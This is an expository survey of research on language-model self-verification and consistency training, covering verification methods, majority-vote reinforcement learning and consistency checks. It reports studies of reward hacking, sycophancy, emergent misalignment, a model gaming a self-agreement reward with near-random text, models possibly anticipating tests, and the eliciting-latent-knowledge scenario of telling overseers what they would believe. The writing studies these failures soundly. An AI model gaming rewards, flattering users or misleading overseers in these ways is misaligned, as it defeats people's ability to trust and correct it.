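MirageCheck, the repair method in *Verification Mirage*, tries to narrow the task of checking. It uses the same model throughout and rechecks only the answers that model has accepted. First, the model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. In a separate step, it compares the two answers and writes a neutral question about what in the image would distinguish them. If one answer puts a lesion in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the lesion is on. The model then answers that question from the image with both answers hidden. Finally, it decides which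 answer the observation supports, without knowing which one it originally accepted.

MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from 71% to about 45%, averaged over the models. True acceptance also fell, from about 81% to 64%, so their ratio, t/f, rose from 1.15 to 1.4. An accepted answer would then be right about half the time, compared with 41% before any checking. Rejecting more answers doesn't fully explain the improvement. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers, from 56.4% to 64.2%, while randomly rejecting the same number of answers lowered it to 55.3%.

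MirageCheck took about nine requests to the model per answer where the researchers counted them. It didn't improve balanced accuracy on the hardest dataset, and it raised Phi-4's average by less than a point. When the models revised their answers over five rounds of feedback, ordinary self-checking lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while MirageCheck left it almost unchanged at 41.3%.

Extra information is useful only if it bears on the question. In another experiment, the researchers asked whether a marked structure was in the left or right half of an image, or the upper or lower half. Without help, judges gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. Giving them a true but irrelevant coordinate, such as the height for a left-or-right question, lowered this to 44%, while giving them the relevant one raised it to 57%. Even then, the judges often failed to use a number that was enough to answer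 the question, so a small model may need more than the right evidence.

Larger models can use evidence to check much longer pieces of work. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 produce reports, spreadsheets and other office work. Each model made ten attempts at a task, then checked them against the source files. In one illustration, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and a third takes it from the final version. Because the figures differ, the checker looks up which report is current. All three attempts also give the amount in dollars, and the checker can discover that it should be in euros only by looking at the source file.

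On one benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values on which all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed were wrong. Some of these were omissions, since leaving out the same required item counted as agreement. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Disagreements were therefore useful for the checker to investigate, and a majority vote would have discarded many of the right answers.

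VeriHarness uses one process to resolve disagreements between attempts and another to look for faults in what all the attempts share. It then chooses the best attempt and revises it. This raised the average score over five benchmarks from 47.2 to 53.4 for Gemini and from 49.6 to 56.1 for Claude. A simpler checker with the same files and tools, which also revised its choice, reached 50.7 and 53.1. VeriHarness also had a library of human-written checks, such as making sure that a growth rate covers the years in its label, so part of its advantage came from human knowledge of how such work goes wrong.

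Shared errors remained the harder problem. On the same benchmark, choosing among Claude's attempts improved the score by 6.1 points when they disagreed and by 0.6 when they all gave the same answer. The process that looked for shared errors never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it missed some shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct earlier result while the mistake was in a later step. Zhang and colleagues then let the model write new checks after studying its graded failures. On both benchmarks where they tried this, the model wrote an instruction not to count a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the earlier attempts.

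## Training a model to agree with itself

VeriHarness uses disagreement as a clue to where errors are, but developers can also train a model to agree with itself. Consistency training rewards this agreement, usually without correct answers to learn from. It uses agreement as evidence that an answer is true, while also changing how often the model agrees with itself.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its judging mode accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones. If we train the generating mode until it writes only the accepted answers, in the same proportions, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. But if the judging mode hasn't changed, it now accepts everything the model writes, including every wrong answer. Agreement has risen from 60% to 100%, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, t/f, has dropped from 3 to 1, and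 another round of training would achieve nothing. Alpaca followed roughly this pattern when Li and colleagues trained it on pairs that agreed. Its accuracy rose in the first round but not in the next two.

That example is optimistic because it assumes that training doesn't change the judge. If training also changes the judge, the two modes can agree more without any gain in accuracy.

### The case for consistency as a goal

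Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should nevertheless make self-consistency a general training goal. Developers mostly train models on one prompt and one response at a time, but some faults are visible only when responses are compared. For example, a sycophantic model, which tells users what they want to hear, may give each user a sensible-looking answer, but its answers to the same question change with the user's opinion. Comparing responses can also reveal that a model has learned "A is B" but can't use it to answer a question about B, accepts a new fact along with claims that contradict it, or gives explanations that don't match its behavior.

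Their general objective takes two related prompts, x₁ and x₂, and samples a response to each, y₁ and y₂. A function φ scores how well the responses fit together, and training tries to raise its average:

E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

For sycophancy, the prompts ask the same question but reveal different opinions, and φ is 0 if the answers match and −1 if they don't. The objective also covers the generating and judging modes, since one prompt can ask for an answer and the other for a verdict on it. Pres and colleagues say its special cases include RankAlign, the fine-tuning by Li and colleagues, and training that uses a model's own verdicts as rewards.

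Training for consistency is attractive because we can often tell how two answers should be related without knowing what either should be. For the same reason, φ can be as high for false answers as for true ones, like the payoff in the consensus game. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and should then reject claims that contradict this. Meiji had several successors, but a model whose answers were all consistent with the false claim would get a perfect score.

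Pres and colleagues concede that empty solutions can satisfy the objective too. A model that refuses every question never contradicts itself. They therefore add a second objective, L, which depends on data or external rewards, or keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself:

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Any information about which answers are true has to come from L or from what the model already knows. On questions that nobody can grade, L can do little more than keep the model near its starting point, as the penalty in the consensus game does.

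The same dependence is explicit in calibration, which Pres and colleagues treat as consistency between a model's stated chance of answering correctly and its success rate over repeated attempts. They acknowledge that computing the success rate requires someone or something other than the model to mark the attempts. Without those marks, a model could at most learn to predict how often it will repeat an answer.

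They also consider the objection that a model could consistently follow an unsafe policy. Strong pressure for consistency, the objection continues, might also help the model form a picture of itself and anticipate when people are testing it. They reply that a model that describes its own behavior reliably should be easier to oversee. That may be right, but it assumes that the training makes the descriptions match the behavior, rather than making both look good to whoever scores them.

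### Seven methods on deliberately faulty models

What happens if the model already has a fault when consistency training begins? Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking** is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes only the known tests or by choosing the most lenient grader.
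- **Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behavior that results from narrow training. These models learned to give risky financial advice and then answered unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer. The models practiced on problems in which the user had found the right greatest common divisor, then faced users who were wrong, such as one who thought that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8. (It is 6.)
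- **Spurious correlation** is reliance on a cue that merely happened to go with the right answer in training. In this case, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive in training, but not in the test.

The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured whether the fault became more or less common. In five, the faulty model wrote new answers and trained on them. The other two, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT), trained it to treat pairs of prompts alike.

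| Method | What it does | Uses the judging mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | Keeps the answer with the highest average log probability out of three | No |
| Diverse-Decoding | Generates three answers in different ways, and a separate model picks one | No |
| Multi-View Consistency | Keeps an answer if it matches one the model gives in another format | No |
| Self-Refinement | Has the model review its draft and improve it | Partly |
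| Self-Rewarding | Has the model score its answer from 0 to 5, then trains on the score and answer together | Yes |
| BCT | Trains the model to respond to a prompt with a biasing cue as it would without the cue | No |
| ACT | Does the same for the model's internal activity | No |

Most of these methods enforce agreement between samples, formats or prompts, not between generating and judging. Even Self-Rewarding, as implemented here, keeps answers with low scores, so the model learns to write a verdict next to each answer but isn't rewarded for writing answers that it accepts.

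Reward hacking became less common in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy in only 25%. For spurious correlation the figure was 50%, which suggests no systematic effect. (The paper counts 602 runs, but its totals for the four faults add up to 682, apparently because the smaller figure includes only half of the 160 BCT and ACT runs.)

The next table gives the results for models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each cell shows the share of runs in which the fault became less common, then the average change in percentage points. The last row is a control that retrained models on their own unselected answers.

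| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | 44% / −2.8 | 45% / 0.0 | 12% / +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | 80% / −27.7 | 38% / +0.2 | 42% / −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | 44% / −2.0 | 74% / −1.4 | 20% / +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | 80% / −11.6 | 76% / −5.3 | 24% / +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | 40% / −1.5 | 68% / −1.9 | 24% / +6.0 |
| BCT | 95% / −48.5 | 95% / −17.5 | 35% / +10.0 |
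| ACT | 100% / −55.2 | 95% / −17.2 | 10% / +18.8 |
| Control | 70% / −7.1 | 80% / −0.8 | 30% / −0.7 |

BCT and ACT account for much of the overall drop in reward hacking. With the other five methods, reward hacking fell in only about 58% of runs on these models. The large reductions under BCT and ACT may have occurred because the models lost most of their abilities and could no longer exploit tests. Models trained with BCT and ACT averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, respectively, where guessing gets 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. The paper's breakdown of MMLU scores by model doesn't match these averages, though, so how much ability they lost is uncertain.

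BCT and ACT made sycophancy worse even though other researchers had developed them partly to reduce it. Africa and Mani point out that the earlier work started with ordinary models, whose responses without the biasing cue were mostly sound. These methods copy whatever the model does without the cue, including any fault already there.

### Selection or retraining?

Africa and Mani prove a result about methods that score several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the fault is at least as common after selection as before, and sampling more candidates never makes it less common. If η never rises with the score, both effects reverse.

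Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one, and a fault appears in 80% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer has the fault 60% of the time. The best of three answers is a high-scoring one seven times out of eight, so it has the fault 75% of the time. If the fault were equally common at both scores, selecting the best answer would not change how often it appears, just as a judge's approval provides no information when t/f is 1.

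Africa and Mani found that η was mostly flat, varying by less than 10 points between low and high scores. In one example of reward hacking, it ranged from 47% to 56%. If that increase were steady, keeping the best of three answers would make the fault only about 2 points more common. That is too small to explain the biggest changes in the table, but it isn't negligible next to an average rise in sycophancy of about 4 points. Sampling more candidates didn't reliably strengthen the effect on reward hacking. With Self-Rewarding, the reduction in reward hacking was largest with a single candidate and disappeared with eight.

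In the control, four of the models wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and then trained on those answers without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, at least as often as with most of the consistency methods. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from retraining a model on its own output, which shifts the style and content of its answers, rather than from enforcing agreement.

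Sycophancy barely changed in the control, but it rose by about 4 points on average with the five methods that retrain on new answers. Africa and Mani infer that scoring and selection contribute to the rise. The evidence for this is weak, because only Multi-View Consistency differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042), and most of the methods sampled answers at random while the control did not. The two methods with the largest increases, Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, also don't select among candidates. They are the only two that involve the judging mode. Asking a sycophantic model to review its work might reinforce its tendency to approve, but neither method differed significantly from the control.

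Nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy across the five smaller models came from one of them, Llama-3.1-8B without chat training. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average over 25 runs, while that of the instruction-tuned version changed by −0.2. The 25% figure for sycophancy counts only runs in which it fell, so the other 75% may include runs with no change. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the effect, but warn that developers may apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

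Africa and Mani's broader hypothesis is that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one attempt to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. To measure this, they compared a small and a large Llama model's answers to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, but this comparison doesn't show how much one model's answers vary between attempts. The effect of training also depended on model size. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking became more common in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, and emergent misalignment became less common in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently, but they had only one run per model and method.

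### Rewarding the majority answer

Training on agreement can also damage a model that, unlike the models in that study, had no faults at the start. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Solutions that reached the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely. This method uses agreement among samples from the generating mode and involves no judging mode, but it raises the same question about what agreement is worth once a model is trained to produce it.

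At first, rewarding self-agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and accuracy on new problems rose to roughly double its starting level. But on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Shafayat and colleagues note that this is an optimal strategy for earning the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

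*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The voting reward kept rising while accuracy and the share of rewards that matched the true answers both fell. Adjusting the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Four rewards based on the model's confidence also failed, in different ways. For example, rewarding the probability of the whole text produced very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty about each token produced repetition.

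He and colleagues also show mathematically why votes can entrench an error. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer to a problem, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from its current behavior. If one round of training fully maximizes the reward minus this penalty, then

new odds = p/(1 − p) × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. The formula contains no term for whether the answer is right, so it amplifies a wrong majority as quickly as a right one. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards, the answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model's confidence in its original answer increased.

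Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that voting rewards gave lasting improvements only to models with extra mathematical training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The formula treats each problem in isolation, so it can't explain why accuracy on new problems rises. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the rise by looking at many problems together. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of weights. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the weights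 in the same direction.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the rewards for one model in two ways. One flipped them at random. The other followed a rule based on length, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right. They then estimated how closely the average training step matched the step that correct rewards would produce. In the table, 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. (Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.)

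| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Match with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random errors cancelled out, but the same number of errors with a common pattern ruined the training. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones, and the match was close to 1 in all five models tested. Krestnikov found something similar in tiny models, where random errors also did less harm than a consistent false rule.

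Wilson and colleagues also found that training on votes can correct errors on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a mathematics test. After 20 steps of training on votes from other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Training on correct answers still worked better than training on votes. On the whole test, training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from correct answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with correct answers. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give its earlier majority answer in a single try.

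These training runs were short, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster from step to step than random errors would. The later collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw is consistent with the explanation. Giving the same answer to every problem is an error shared across the batch, and such errors don't cancel out.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail for widely held misconceptions as well. Whether they do depends on what the misconceptions have in common. Training on a myth about knuckles and a myth about mirrors might change the weights in unrelated ways, but if a model gets both wrong because it favors familiar claims, rewarding its majority answers could strengthen that general tendency. Wilson and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their prediction remains untested.

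### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of the DAPO data. They also tried collecting all the votes from the original model before training. The model then couldn't earn more reward by changing what counted as the majority answer, and training stayed stable with similar accuracy. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, however, the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced much less of the improvement that correct rewards produce.

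*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes it harder for a model to agree with itself on a wrong answer by using votes on reworded versions of each question as well as on the original. In three models, the accuracy of the votes fell sharply under ordinary majority training but stayed stable with this method. Rewording wouldn't expose a misconception that the model repeats in every version, though. Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without correct answers by picking those where the votes agreed most. This works where agreement is already a good sign that an answer is correct, but it leaves out the problems on which a model most needs correcting.

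Preparing the model beforehand also helps. Rahman and colleagues got a small Llama model to learn from votes by first training it on worked reasoning. The gains were larger if the model had also been trained on more mathematical text. But they kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the method used correct answers at an earlier stage.

He and colleagues see more promise in rewards from checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as running a program against tests or having a computer verify a proof. They also report early evidence that, on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, a model can keep improving without collapse by learning from its own verification of answers. Lu and colleagues found self-checking most useful on these same tasks. Factual questions are rarely easier to check than to answer, so a reward from the model's own judging mode doesn't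 have this advantage there.

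## Checking models whose answers people cannot grade

Working out what agreement is worth has so far required graded answers, because the true and false acceptance rates, t and f, can't be computed without them. Once a model outperforms people at a task, there may be nobody to grade its answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed looking for contradictions instead. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

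Each check by Fluri and colleagues uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong. But the answers can satisfy the relation and all be wrong, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no bugs doesn't mean there are none. Comparing a model's generating and judging modes has the same limitation. When ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8" and then rejected 15, one of its replies had to be wrong. The check would have missed the error if ChatGPT had answered 16 and then accepted it.

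### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines beat every human player, so people can't reliably grade an engine's rating of a single position. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Some changes to a position shouldn't affect its rating, such as rotating a board that has no pawns, swapping the two players' pieces, or playing the only legal move. The rating should also stay about the same after the engine's recommended move is played. This last check comes closest to comparing a generating mode with a judging mode, because the engine proposes a move and then rates the result.

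| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, rotated or mirrored | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players' pieces swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black that lowered its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did, so a low failure rate depends partly on how hard the testers looked.

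The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves much more often when they forecast events. The probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 52.6%. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failures fell to 2.9%, but its answers became slightly less consistent across rewordings of a question. Fixing one kind of contradiction may therefore just make the check for it less informative.

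They also had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. They suspect that contradictions were rarer here because the model had only a few facts about each suspect and could apply a simple rule. A consistent rule can still be bad, since a model that refused bail to everyone would also pass this test.

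### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasts are a good test of whether consistency goes with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measures inconsistency by the profit it would guarantee a trader. If a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader who bets against both at those odds makes money whoever wins. The paper measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

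More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but this depended on the check. One check tested whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, a measure of error, on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Another check tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, which a forecaster can satisfy by answering 50% to every question. The correlations for this check were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that obeyed the rule better tended to be less accurate.

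Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the correlation exists because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A better test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. They adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

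Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a newer model, GPT-5.1, that could search the news. For each question, they generated related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts together. The table compares this method with others, showing changes from the original forecasts. "Sums" refers to probabilities that should add up to 100%, and "order" to cases where one event can't be likelier than another.

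| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent values | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model as reviser | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one of them made the forecasts worse. The most accurate method left some contradictions. Its training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes. Without access to the reasoning behind the forecasts, the reviser improved the Brier score by 2.7% instead of 9.3%. The gain in accuracy seems to have come largely from this extra information, not from consistency alone.

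### Estimating accuracy from agreement rates

Under strong assumptions, agreement rates alone do reveal how accurate several judges are. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked out how for yes/no questions. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the accuracies of two judges whose errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

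aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

which rearranges to

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

The agreement rate between two judges gives one equation with two unknowns, the judges' accuracies. An agreement rate of 74% is consistent with accuracies of 90% and 80%, 100% and 74%, or about 85% each. Comparing the generating and judging modes of one model leaves at least this much ambiguity.

A third judge adds one unknown but two equations. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The left sides of the three equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve judge 1 and dividing by the other gives

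(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, or else 10%, 20% and 30%. Judges that reverse every verdict agree with one another exactly as often as before, which is also how the consensus game can settle on a false code. Platanios and colleagues rule out the low accuracies by assuming that every judge does better than chance. For popular misconceptions, that may be false.

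The assumption of independence fails if the judges are all too lenient, even if they never influence each other. Suppose half the answers are right, and each of three judges accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Each judge's accuracy is 60%. Because their errors fall mostly on the wrong answers, each pair agrees 70% of the time, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 82%.

The formula also overestimates the accuracy of strong judges that share errors. Three judges with 92% accuracy and the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured would agree about 94% of the time. The formula would put their accuracy at about 97%, which implies an error rate less than half the true 8%. Three copies of the same judge would always agree, so the formula would put their accuracy at 100%.

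Platanios and colleagues found that the independence assumption failed in their own data. Their classifiers decided whether a phrase named, for instance, a city or a river, and each used different evidence, such as the phrase's spelling or the verbs that appeared with it. Even so, pairs of classifiers made errors together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With three classifiers and the formula above, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible.

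To relax the assumption, they treated the rate at which each group of classifiers errs together as a further unknown. This always leaves more unknowns than equations, so they chose the solution in which the errors were as close to independent as the agreement rates allowed. With four classifiers, this cut the average error in the accuracy estimates to 0.5 points. On a harder task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4 with eight. The method is reasonable for classifiers that use different evidence, but it would probably overestimate the accuracy of language models trained on much the same text.

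In a follow-up, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints, such as the rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive categories. They treated agreement as a sign that the classifiers were right and a broken constraint as proof that at least one was wrong. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four datasets.

Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be, whether or not their errors are independent. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 30% of yes/no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those, so their average accuracy can't be above 85%. Agreement on every question, by contrast, is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to find every combination of scores that a group of judges could have, given their answers,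 including combinations in which their errors are correlated. Because this method avoids assumptions about independence, it gives a range of possible accuracies instead of a single estimate.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in courtroom testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement among independent witnesses can establish a story even if each is fairly unreliable, because they would be unlikely to invent the same one. Laurence BonJour later claimed that agreement could do this even if no witness had any initial credibility.

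Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson showed that BonJour's claim fails in the standard probability model. In terms of acceptance rates, let t be the probability that a witness tells the story if it is true and f the probability if it is false. When n independent witnesses tell it,

odds afterwards = odds before × (t/f)ⁿ

Five agreeing witnesses raise a 50% chance to about 88% if t/f is 1.5, but even a thousand leave it at 50% if t/f is 1. Agreement therefore strengthens the case only when each witness already provides some evidence. These figures assume the favorable case in which the witnesses are independent, since the formula multiplies the ratios only then.

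Another limit applies to the formulas philosophers have proposed for measuring how well a set of statements fits together, based on the statements' probabilities. No informative formula of this kind guarantees that, other things being equal, the better-fitting of two sets is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses making the statements are independent, equally reliable and individually credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005.

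Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three reports, S and S′. S is more likely to be true when the witnesses are not very reliable, but S′ is more likely to be true when they are more reliable. A formula based only on the content of the reports ranks the two sets the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. Consistency scores for language models have a similar problem, since they are usually calculated from a model's answers without any independent measure of its reliability.

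The proofs show that higher coherence does not guarantee higher probability, but the two may still tend to go together. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, they did in most cases, for nearly all the established formulas for coherence. Critics also question some of the proofs' assumptions, including the standard definition of independence. There is less dispute that incoherence is a useful warning, and Fluri and colleagues use contradictions this way.

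### Questions that nobody has answered

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to check answers to questions with no known answer. They collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Most were about mathematics and science, and others covered history, mythology and science fiction. Language models wrote answers, other models tried to filter out the wrong ones, and people checked some of the remaining answers.

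The main filter, called a validator, has three stages. In the first, a model guesses the question from the answer alone, then compares its guess with the real question, which catches answers to a different question. The second stage checks for errors of fact and logic, and the third checks whether the whole answer is correct. Each stage runs three times, and a single rejection fails the answer.

Nie and colleagues tested such filters on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. Only about 13% of the judged answers were correct. The last column below is calculated from the reported results.

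| Validator | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 13% | 1.0 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 21% | 1.8 |
| o3, three stages | 34% | 31% | 3.0 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 25% | 40% | 4.5 |

Acceptance by Claude with a simple prompt was no evidence that an answer was right, while acceptance by the best validator more than quadrupled the odds. Most of the answers that validator accepted were still wrong, and it rejected three-quarters of the right ones. Its verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, slightly less than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

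At least one answer passed the three-stage o3 validator for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. By September 2025, people had checked 91 of these questions and found right answers to 10, or 11%, compared with 31% on the exam. The checked answers lean towards wrong ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The validator could also have worked as well as it did on the exam. If about 4% of the models' answers were right before filtering, tripling the odds again would give 11%. All these models are now outdated, but the same calculation applies to newer ones when the questions are hard enough that right answers are rare.

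Nie and colleagues also report that the validator agreed with human reviewers on 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to 25 unsolved questions. This sounds better than it is. The validator accepted three answers and the reviewers accepted one, so the reported figures imply these counts:

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 1 | 2 |
| Validator rejects | 0 | 22 |

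Because both rejected nearly everything, they would have agreed often even if their verdicts were unrelated. The chance of both accepting an answer would be 0.12 × 0.04, and the chance of both rejecting it 0.88 × 0.96, which add up to about 0.85. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieve:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.47

Only one of the 25 answers was right, so a validator that rejected all of them would have agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time and had a kappa of 0. Having only one right answer also makes kappa very uncertain. For the other three models tested, every answer was wrong and the validator rejected them all, so agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined.

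### What is true and what people would believe

UQ relies on people to catch what the validator misses, which doesn't work if people would be fooled too. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system may have detected this, but a person watching the camera feed would say that the diamond is safe.

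Suppose developers train a model to answer questions by rewarding the answers that people think are right. The model could learn to give the answers best supported by the information it has learned, or it could learn to predict what a person would say. Both strategies get the same reward as long as people are right about the training questions. They differ only when people are mistaken, which is when the first strategy would be most useful.

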